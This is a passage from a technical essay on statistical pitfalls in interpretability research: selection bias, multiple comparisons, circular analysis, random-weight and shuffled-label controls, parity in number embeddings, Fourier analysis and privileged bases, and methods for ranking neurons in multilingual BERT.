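Scoring the chosen unit on a held-out set removes this inflation completely, because a unit that guesses at random will be right about half the time on new integers, no matter how many other units it beat. But a held-out set doesn't fix a rule that stops working when the data change, as with the invented unit that mixed parity with size.

Fresh data doesn't expose a proxy either, meaning a different property that tends to go along with the one the researcher wants. Suppose a unit is negative for primes and positive for all other integers. Read as an evenness unit, it is right about every even integer above 2 and every odd prime, which make up 666 of the integers from 1 to 1000 and 635 of those from 1001 to 2000. The best of 200 coin-flip units would reach only about 0.55 on the selection set, so the search could easily choose the primality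 unit, and its held-out accuracy of 0.635 would seem to confirm the choice. The LSTM can't contain a unit that tracks primality this exactly, because the separate search for a primality unit would have found it. But the 0.69 that its chosen unit scored for evenness could come from some other proxy. Only examples where that proxy and evenness disagree would reveal it, as odd integers that are not prime would for the primality unit.

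The protection also disappears if researchers use the held-out set to choose a unit. Suppose they keep the 20 best units from the selection set, score all 20 on the held-out set and report the highest score. If all 20 units do no better than a coin flip, the highest score will average 0.59 with 100 held-out examples and 0.53 with 1,000. The held-out set has become a second selection set, so an unbiased score requires a third set. The same bias arises less visibly when researchers try several layers, thresholds or ranking methods and keep the version that does best on the held-out set.

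### The dead salmon and circular analysis

Neuroscientists ran into these problems with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance would produce about eight "active" voxels. They found 16, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. The excess is unsurprising because neighbouring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to come in clumps.

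Bennett and colleagues found no active voxels after they corrected for multiple comparisons, which means making each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 units and an overall threshold of 0.05, each unit has to reach p < 0.00025. On 100 balanced examples, that requires at least 69 correct answers (or at least 69 wrong ones, since a unit's sign can be flipped). The chance that at least one of 200 coin-flip units passes is then below 5%.

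A threshold this strict can miss real units. A unit with a true accuracy of 0.60 would reach 69 correct out of 100 only about one time in 25, though on 1,000 examples it would nearly always pass the corresponding threshold of about 56%. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, describe the same problem in brain imaging and recommend displaying results below the threshold faintly instead of hiding them. Bennett and colleagues also point out, in the journal version of the salmon study, that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated.

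A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents (its units), using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test pairs each latent with a decoy, called a knockoff, that imitates the latent's correlations with the others but has no link of its own to the labels. A classifier takes the latents and decoys together as input, and a latent passes if the classifier relies on it much more than on its decoy. With a target rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed, and at most about 13 of those should be false positives.

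Enkhbayar treats the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, which doesn't follow. The classifier's penalty favours using few inputs, so it can drop an informative latent if another carries the same information. The error guarantee also depends on treating the latents as normally distributed, a rough approximation for units that are often zero.

Multiple-comparison correction doesn't fix the scores of the units that pass. If a coin-flip unit passes with a score of 69%, its true accuracy is still 50%, and even when a passing unit has real information, luck has usually raised its score. Neuroscientists use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for selecting voxels for an effect and then measuring the effect on the same data.

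The clearest demonstration is in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2009). The researchers tested whether activity in one brain region revealed which task a person was doing and what kind of object they were looking at. They first used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the task and the kind of object with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

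The even runs had already been used to help choose the voxels, so the split into odd and even runs was not a proper held-out test. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the kind of object, so one of the two original findings was real. They also examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them.

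Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found the same practice in 28 of 53 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. To show how easily it goes wrong, they compared temperatures at an Alaskan weather station with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. Because they selected stocks for a strong correlation, the average correlation among those stocks was also strong, at −0.87.

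The commentary *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) agreed that the published correlations were inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The two explanations are compatible, because selection favours units whose scores are raised by chance error, and these errors tend to be larger in small samples. A strict threshold makes the inflation worse in a small sample, because a modest real effect can pass only if chance error increases it a lot.

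### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon experiment with a language model in place of the fish. The model is an untrained BERT, a Transformer that normally learns by filling in missing words but here has random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its vectors over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the sentences' sentiment and the principal components of each layer, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Several components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05.

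These correlations are weak, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about one component in 20 will pass even if none is related to sentiment. A Bonferroni or false-discovery correction would probably remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon.

The same experiment has a second result that no such correction would remove. A probe trained on the random network's vectors predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This would happen again with new sentences, because positive and negative reviews use different words, and a random network scrambles the information about which words are present without destroying it. The vectors do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the words in the input, not from anything the network learned.

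The appropriate control is to run the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

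What a comparison with a randomised model tests depends on which parts are randomised. In a test on place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude when applied to the embeddings, and about 38% when applied after the random layers. The embeddings therefore already hold a good deal of geographic information, but the trained model's last layers still did clearly better than the random ones.

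Before training, an embedding table like the LSTM's holds unrelated random numbers for each integer. A probe on that table can do no better than guessing on integers it wasn't trained on, so any accuracy above 50% must come from training the embeddings. FastText with digit fragments is different because integers that end in the same digits share fragments. Even with random fragment vectors, a probe might learn which endings are even and do well on larger integers. Testing an untrained copy would show how much of FastText's perfect whole-vector score comes from training the embeddings.

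### Shuffled labels

Random weights test whether the model learned the property. A test with shuffled labels instead measures how much of a score comes from the search, without assuming that the units are independent:

1. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that "even" and "odd" no longer have anything to do with the integers.
2. Repeat the entire search. Fit a probe to every unit, keep the best one and record its score.
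3. Do this B times with different shuffles.
4. Count the shuffles in which the best unit scored at least as high as the best unit with the real labels. Add one to the count and divide by B + 1.

The result is a p-value. Adding one keeps the test valid for any number of shuffles, but with B shuffles the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 shuffles. The units keep their real values, so the correlations between them are the same in the shuffled searches as in the real one.

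The easiest mistake is to shuffle the labels for the winning unit only. Suppose the best of 200 units is right on 63 of 100 examples. A single coin-flip unit does at least this well, in one direction or the other, about 1.2% of the time, so testing only the winner makes the score look significant. But the best of 200 independent coin-flip units would average about 65, so 63 is slightly below what we would expect by chance.

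### Nested cross-validation

Researchers with few examples often don't want to set aside a fixed test set. They can instead use cross-validation, in which each part of the data (a fold) serves in turn as the test set, as in Fu and colleagues' probes. The score is fair only if the researcher chooses the unit again for each test fold, without using that fold. In nested cross-validation, an outer loop holds out one fold at a time, and an inner loop uses the remaining folds to choose the unit and any other settings. The researcher then scores the choice on the held-out fold and averages the results over the outer folds.

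The average across folds measures the search, because the search may select different units in different folds. If it selects the same unit in every fold, the average is close to a score for that unit. The average can still be good when each fold yields a different unit, but then it isn't the score of any single unit.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, follow the essential rule of choosing units without using the test data. They looked for neurons whose values at the end of a question predict whether a language model will hallucinate, meaning that it will present a false statement as fact. They split 8,000 examples into three folds and, for each test fold, ranked the neurons using only the other two. They also kept different wordings of the same fact in one fold, because otherwise a probe could succeed on the test fold by recognising facts from its training data.

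### Randomly chosen units

An honest score still doesn't show that the selected units are special. For that, researchers compare them with units drawn at random from the same model, training the same kind of probe on equally many of them. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did this with 50 random draws for each of three models. These are the AUCs for sets of several thousand neurons:

| Model | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
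|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.507 |
| Qwen | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.515 |
| Llama | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.520 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The ranking carries some information, since the lowest-ranked neurons perform close to chance. But it scores each neuron separately, so it can fill the set with neurons that repeat the same information, while a random set is more varied. Without the random column, a reader could easily have taken 0.825 as evidence that the search had found the neurons responsible for hallucination.

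Selection mattered more when the probe could use only a few neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues took the top 4 to 256 neurons from their ranking and tested them on two other sets of questions. For each set size, they drew 250 random sets that matched the selected set's number of neurons in each layer, because some layers carry much more of the signal than others. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size, with the largest gaps at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, they beat it for Mistral up to 64 neurons and for Llama up to 128, but never for Qwen.

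Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. Selected neurons predicted hallucinations better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference was gone by about 300. In all four models, 500 random neurons from the best layer predicted hallucinations better than the whole layer did. As with the LSA embeddings, a probe with more inputs had more ways to overfit. The researchers chose the best layer by the same kind of score that they report, which probably inflates the figures a little but doesn't much affect the comparison between random and selected neurons.

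Selection should help most when choosing a single unit, the smallest possible set, so a random unit is a weak baseline for the selected one. Matching the random units to the selected ones in other respects makes the comparison more demanding, which matters especially for interventions. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that respond to a particular language. Shifting them damaged the model's performance in that language, while an equally large shift to random neurons in the same layers had about 1% of the effect.

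*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses an even stricter control for attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions in the text. For each selected head, the researchers picked substitutes with similar measured properties from the same layer, and used them to assemble 200 control sets. In one case, the selected heads had an effect of 0.410 on the model's behaviour, and no control set exceeded 0.054. In another, the selected heads' effect of 0.240 would have looked convincing by itself, but at least one control set reached 0.250.

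## Parity in the number embeddings of language models

A linear probe can read parity almost perfectly from the number embeddings of many language models. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and the kappa for parity was at least 99.4% in every one. This does not establish that each model has an evenness unit, because a vector can encode parity almost perfectly even when no single unit predicts it much better than chance.

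### How a direction can beat every unit

Suppose the embedding of each even integer is a vector m plus noise, and that of each odd integer is −m plus noise, where the noise is independent across units and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold for unit i is then zero. With that threshold, the unit classifies an integer correctly with probability Φ(|mᵢ|), where mᵢ is the i-th entry of m and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

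A classifier that uses the whole vector multiplies each unit by its mᵢ and adds the results. For an even integer, the total averages m₁² + m₂² + … = |m|², where |m| is the length of m. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of |m|, so the average is |m| standard deviations above zero. The accuracy is therefore Φ(|m|), which is the highest any direction can achieve.

If |m| is 3 and all of 100 units have an equal share of it, each mᵢ is 3/√100 = 0.3. The accuracy then depends on how many units the probe combines:

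| Units combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 25 | 93% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

Rotating the axes so that the first one points along m gives a new unit 1 that averages 3 for even integers and −3 for odd ones. This unit scores 99.9% by itself, while the other 99 units fall to exactly 50%. The rotation preserves every distance between embeddings, and the whole vector still scores 99.9%. The squares of the mᵢ always add up to 9, and a rotation only changes how that total is divided among the units. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) proves a similar result for its own measure of how interpretable a unit is. No rotation changes the average over all units, but a rotation can make the first few more interpretable and the rest less so. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes a method for making word embeddings more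 interpretable by rotating them until each row or column has only a few large values, with no loss of information.

Units rarely share parity information equally, and one unit rarely holds all of it. In a random orientation, some units get a larger share than others. The largest of 100 values of |mᵢ| averages about 0.82, which gives an accuracy of about 79%. A search could therefore find a fairly good evenness unit even if the embedding's axes have no special connection with parity.

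The noise in real embeddings is not independent, which can make the gap between the units and the vector even wider. Suppose unit 1 is s + p and unit 2 is s − p, where p is 1 for even integers and −1 for odd ones, and s is noise with a standard deviation of 10 that both units share. Each unit alone scores 54%, but subtracting one from the other cancels s and gives the parity every time. For correlated noise with covariance matrix Σ, the best accuracy is

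Φ(√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m))

which reduces to Φ(|m|) when the noise is independent. Correlated noise may be why FastText without digit fragments scored 1.00 with the whole vector and only 0.59 with its chosen unit. In a random orientation with independent noise, the best of 100 units should reach at least 75% when the whole vector is that accurate, although the change of range could also have lowered the unit's score.

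### Which embeddings have a reason to align with their axes

For many embedding methods, the training objective leaves the orientation open. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that LSA, word2vec and GloVe all learn two tables, U for contexts and V for words, and that the objective depends only on their product. For any invertible matrix C,

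(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV

so CV is exactly as good a set of word vectors as V. C can be a rotation, and it can also stretch or shear the space. Stretching changes the angles between word vectors, so it can affect how an embedding performs on tests of word similarity. Rotation changes no angles, and these tests cannot detect it. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the practical consequence, which is that two runs of the same method on the same corpus produce spaces with random orientations.

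LSA is an exception because singular value decomposition gives one solution. It makes the axes orthogonal and orders them by singular value, which measures how much of the table each axis accounts for. Carrington and colleagues show that constraints of this kind, together with a rule for choosing signs, make the solution unique. Some researchers then multiply each axis by a power of its singular value to improve performance on word tasks. This does not affect a single-unit probe, because the probe's weight can undo the scaling. An evenness unit in LSA therefore reflects the corpus, and a second run would reproduce it.

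The input embeddings of a neural network, whether an LSTM or a Transformer, can be rotated as freely as word2vec vectors, because the first layer's weights can undo any rotation.

The freedom ends where a network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Take the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation has changed the result, so the axes of a hidden layer matter to the computation in a way that the axes of an input table do not. (In Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, hidden-layer neurons turn out to be as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders.)

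Whether the axes of an LSTM's number embeddings are arbitrary can depend on whether the network shares one embedding table between input and output. With a shared table, the network scores each possible next word by the dot product of that word's embedding with the final hidden state. In the usual LSTM design, functions that act on each unit separately produce this hidden state directly, so the shared table has the same axes as the hidden layer.

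### How an optimiser can favour the axes

Training may favor some axes of a vector space even when the architecture favors none. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a Transformer reads from and adds to. Because the layers read and write through weight matrices, the vector's axes should be arbitrary, and a feature should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of d units. But in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 units, a typical layer had 20 to 60 units that sometimes took extreme values.

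Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes. Changing the normalisation layers so that they no longer depended on the axes did not remove the heavy tails. Numerical rounding was not the cause either, since rotating a finished model barely affected its predictions. They then trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It performed as well as the original, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. A Transformer evidently doesn't need privileged axes in its residual stream, and the main remaining candidate for the cause was the optimiser, Adam.

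The path of training with Adam depends on the choice of axes, because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves them in a ratio of 3 to 1, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotated the axes so that the gradient lay along one of them, that step would follow the gradient exactly.

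Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimisers. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, although the latter run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

These experiments concern a few units with extreme values, so they show that Adam can favour the axes but not that it puts a property such as evenness on one of them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. In small Transformers trained separately, the axes of the residual stream differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation, and one matrix fitted to a single batch of activations was enough to transfer sparse-autoencoder features between models. If each property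 had its own unit, the models would differ mainly in the order of their units. De Varda and colleagues measured only a small advantage for the original axes, which also suggests that any alignment is weak.

An optimiser without this bias would make a useful comparison for number embeddings. Muon, a newer optimiser, is a candidate because it adjusts its steps across the singular directions of the gradient matrix, while Adam adjusts them parameter by parameter (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). But standard versions of Muon leave out the embedding table, according to *MuonIO* (2026). Fu and colleagues trained some of their models with Muon but still used a variant of Adam for the embeddings.

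### Parity as a wave

Researchers often describe number embeddings in terms of waves, and parity is the simplest case. A single direction can represent parity because cos(πn) is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n. The matching sine wave, sin(πn), is zero at every integer, so it adds no information.

Other remainders usually need two directions. A natural way to represent the remainder after division by 5 is to place the integers at five points on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5). The cosine alone is 0.31 for remainders 1 and 4 and −0.81 for remainders 2 and 3, so it does not distinguish 1 from 4 or 2 from 3. A slanted direction gives five different values, but the closest two are at most 0.36 apart, compared with 1.18 between neighbours on the circle, so much less noise is enough to mix them up. The same problem affects the last digit, which corresponds to ten points on a circle.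 Of these properties, evenness is the most likely to have its own unit.

To find waves in an embedding, Fu and colleagues apply a Fourier transform across the integers. For each frequency, it multiplies the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on by a wave of that frequency and adds up the results. For parity the wave is just +1, −1, +1, −1, so the transform is

(sum of even embeddings − sum of odd embeddings)/√N

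for N integers. Its squared length is called the power. If the even embeddings average m and the odd ones −m, the power at period 2 is N|m|².

A spike at period 2 means that the power there is well above the power at neighbouring frequencies, so the average even embedding is far from the average odd one. The power does not measure the noise around those averages, although accuracy depends on it. The power also stays the same under any rotation of the embedding space, so it cannot show which units contain the period-2 wave.

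### Fourier spikes without readable parity

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues found models that have the spike but fail the probe. They trained several networks of around 300 million parameters, including Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each integer from 0 to 999 had its own embedding of 1,024 units. They scored linear probes by tenfold cross-validation and averaged the scores over three random seeds.

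| Representation | Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa for parity | Kappa for last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Frequency of the number in the text | yes | chance | chance |

A kappa of 96% for parity corresponds to an accuracy of 98%. If the Transformer's noise were independent and its orientation random, the best of its 1,024 units would score only about 59%. The best of 1,024 units that carry no information about parity would score about 55% on the same 1,000 integers by chance. A search over single units could therefore easily miss a property that the whole vector encodes almost perfectly.

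The last row of the table is a control that uses no model and represents each integer only by its frequency in the training text. Round numbers are presumably more common than their neighbours, which would produce spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 because every multiple of 10 is even. Frequency alone can therefore explain a model's spikes. But a threshold on frequency does not separate even integers from odd ones, because frequency also varies for many other reasons. To confirm that frequency is enough to produce the spikes, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the same frequency distribution. A Transformer trained on the scrambled text still developed the spikes, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

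Less drastic changes to the text show what the Transformer learns parity from. When the researchers prevented each number from interacting with any other number, the kappa for parity was still 85.9%, so the surrounding words must contain a good deal of information about parity. The same change reduced the kappa for the last digit from 85.4% to 45.0%. That kappa was lower still, at 28.8%, when the researchers instead kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text.

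A linear probe's performance also depends on which property it predicts. The Transformer's kappa for the remainder after division by 5 was 63.5%, well below its 85.4% for the last digit, even though the last digit determines that remainder. Converting the probe's predicted last digits to remainders would give a kappa of at least 83%. The direct probe probably does worse because it has to put integers ending in 0 and 5, for example, in the same class, and the two groups may lie in different parts of the space.

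### Why a spike is not enough

In the first part of a theorem relating power to probes, Fu and colleagues state that without power at period T or its harmonics (the frequencies 2/T, 3/T and so on), no linear probe can predict the remainder better than chance. This is true of a fitted logistic regression but not of every linear classifier. Suppose a unit has the values −1, −1 and 2 for three even integers and 0 for each of three odd ones. Both groups average zero, so the power at period 2 is zero, yet labelling every value below −0.5 as even gets five of the six right. Logistic regression does not find this rule because, when the groups have equal averages and sizes, its loss is lowest at a weight of zero. Equal averages do rule out perfect separation, because if a threshold separated all the even integers' values from all the odd ones', the two averages would also be on opposite sides of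 it.

The second part of the theorem states that the power can be as large as we like while the best linear classifier does barely better than chance. The proof uses an embedding with a single unit,

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

where n mod T is the remainder and ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of complete blocks of T below n. A sets the distance between remainders, and B sets how far the values drift from one block to the next. With T = 2 and A = 1, two choices of B give these values:

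| Integer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

In both rows, each odd integer's value is exactly 1 above the value of the even integer before it. The even and odd averages are therefore 1 apart, and the power at period 2 is 250 for the integers from 0 to 999. With the small drift, all the even integers have values below 0.5 and all the odd ones have values of at least 1, so a threshold classifies them perfectly. With the larger drift, even and odd integers alternate along the line. Any threshold then leaves nearly equal numbers of even and odd integers on each side, so the best accuracy is 50.1%.

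However, a large power does not always produce a visible spike. When B = 2, e(n) is just n, and the power at period 2 is still 250, but neighbouring frequencies have almost the same power, so there is no visible spike. When B = 1.5, the peak is only about 1.8 times as high as its neighbours. The construction proves the point about power, but the LSTM and the raw frequencies are better evidence that a conspicuous spike can be misleading.

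The probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the class averages relative to the scatter in the same direction. Fu and colleagues measure this with Fisher's discriminant, which for two classes is mᵀΣ⁻¹m, the quantity under the square root in the accuracy formula. For the last digit, their LSTM had more Fourier power than the Transformer, but its discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. The LSTM's embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, and the scatter in the high-variation directions obscures the wave.

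### Two LSTMs with opposite results

A probe on the whole vector predicted evenness with an accuracy of 0.93 for the LSTM that Ryskina and Knight trained on OEIS, but did no better than chance for the one trained on web text. The choice of test integers cannot explain the difference, because Ryskina and Knight used the harder test.

The training data contained the information needed to learn parity, since a Transformer learned it from the same web text as the LSTM. The LSTM may still have missed parity because it can predict words in that text well while largely ignoring it. Fu and colleagues found that adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's kappa for parity from chance to 85%. The ratio between the largest and smallest variance of its embeddings fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Cutting the network from 12 layers to 4 without adding these connections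 did not help.

These results suggest that web text gives a weak signal about parity, and that a deep LSTM without residual connections fails to turn this signal into a readable form. The much stronger signal in OEIS may be enough for a plain LSTM.

Using one table for both input and output may have made things worse. A number's embedding then helps determine how often the network predicts that number, so frequency can account for much of the variation among the embeddings. Fu and colleagues note that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw frequencies. A network with a separate output table has less need to store frequency in its input embeddings.

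Part of the gap could also come from the probe. In each round of cross-validation, Fu and colleagues trained the probe on about 900 integers, with 1,024 units each. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit even random labels, so it may miss a weak signal that a probe on fewer units would find. Ryskina and Knight had 1,000 training integers and at most a few hundred units. The Transformer's probe also used 1,024 units and succeeded, so the number of units cannot be the whole explanation, but it could have kept the probe from detecting weak parity information in the LSTM. Training both LSTMs on both corpora and using the same probe throughout would separate these explanations.

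Parity can be missing even when a task seems to require it. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers to add six-digit numbers written in different bases. In base 10 the models learned to represent parity, but in base 16 the probes stayed at chance, although the last digit determines parity in both bases. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, whereas addition modulo 16 does not split this way. That explains why the model might not break the task into parts, but the missing parity is still surprising because the parity of a sum in base 16 depends only on the parities of the two numbers.

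### Shared waves do not mean shared units

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They ranked the wave frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that all eight models had the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, which makes the result less remarkable. They did not find the same agreement for other tokens, so the similarity is specific to numbers.

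The study's probes are stronger evidence than matching frequencies, which can occur without parity being readable. The researchers designed a probe that has to describe the numbers with sine waves, learning each wave's frequency, height and starting point. They used it to identify which integer from 0 to 999 appeared in a piece of ordinary text, and tested it on integers it had not seen in training. It was more than 90% accurate in most tests, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A probe that identifies the integer also identifies its parity, so the vectors contain far more than a difference in averages.

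Neither result is evidence of an evenness unit. Rotating the embeddings leaves the power at every frequency unchanged, so two models can have identical waves without having any similar units. Štefánik and colleagues describe some layers as concentrating numerical information in a few features and others as scattering it across many, but each of these features is a weighted combination of the model's units that the probe computes.

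### A parity neuron in Llama 3

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report a single parity neuron in *Modular Arithmetic*, but it is in a hidden layer rather than the embeddings. They studied how language models add and subtract three-digit numbers, and gave each hidden neuron a Fisher score, which measures how well its activation distinguishes between different pairs of digits. Then they looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of the three digit positions in ten layers of Llama 3 8B, up to 600 neurons in all. Neuron 136 in layer 19 responded to whether the result was even.

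A hidden layer is a more likely place for such a neuron than an embedding table. Its units have a privileged basis, and the parity of a sum requires a nonlinear step. The sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd, so

cos(π(a + b)) = cos(πa) × cos(πb)

and no weighted sum of the two parities can give this product. Some part of the network has to compute it, and a nonlinear neuron can help to do so.

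The evidence for this neuron is a heatmap of its average activation for each pair of digits, from what Baeumel and colleagues call a small qualitative study. The heatmap shows a clear pattern but doesn't measure performance on held-out sums. Their interventions don't isolate the neuron either. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in the units-digit group with activations from another sum, Llama 3 8B changed only the last digit, as intended, in 51% of additions. Groups of this kind contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer on average, so the result is weak evidence about any one neuron.

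Other studies sort arithmetic neurons into families but don't single out a parity family. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) assigned a neuron to a pattern, such as a range of results or a remainder, if the prompts that activate it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. This threshold may be lenient for evenness, because about half of all prompts have even results, and so would about half of the prompts that most activate a neuron with no preference. A fairer threshold would depend on how common each pattern is.

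Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used the same families, including one for remainders, but selected neurons more carefully, ranking them on 100 prompts for each operation and running most of their interventions on 100 others. Many of the top neurons were the same whether a problem appeared as symbols, words or Python code. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activations of these shared neurons from the first format into the second corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. This is strong evidence that the model uses the group, but a similar test of neuron 136 would have to change that neuron alone.

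## Ranking neurons for grammar in multilingual BERT

Much research on choosing units concerns grammar. A language model's vector for a word usually reveals whether the word is singular or plural, or in the past or present tense, and researchers have proposed several methods for finding the units responsible. Antverg and Belinkov compared three of them on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. The model is now obsolete, but the problems they found in the usual way of evaluating such methods also affect studies of newer models.

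### Three ways to rank units

There are about 2 × 10²² ways to pick ten units out of 768, so nobody can test every set. Instead, researchers rank the units and take as many as they want from the top.

One method trains a linear probe on all the units and ranks them by the absolute size of their weights. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, choose the weights θ that minimise

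−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂ Σθᵢ²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The second pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the third spreads weight across units that carry similar information. When an attribute has more than two labels, each unit has one weight per label, and Antverg and Belinkov rank units by their average absolute weight.

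The Gaussian ranking comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), which assumes that the vectors for each label follow a multivariate normal distribution. Once researchers have estimated the averages and covariances, they can score any subset of units from the relevant entries, without retraining. A greedy search first takes the unit that best predicts the label by itself, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the prediction. Ranking all 768 units this way means scoring 295,296 subsets. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) instead trains one probe on randomly sampled subsets while learning how often to include each unit, but still uses a greedy search to pick the final set.

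Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, needs no classifier. If q(z) is the average vector of the words with label z, the scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

with the sum over pairs of labels and the absolute value taken separately for each unit. With two labels, this ranks units by the difference between their class averages.

An invented example shows how far these methods can disagree. Three units help distinguish past-tense from present-tense verbs, and their noise is independent and normally distributed.

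| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for past tense | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Average for present tense | −2 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Standard deviation within each tense | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Difference between averages | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Weight in the best linear probe | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Accuracy alone | 84% | 98% | 93% |

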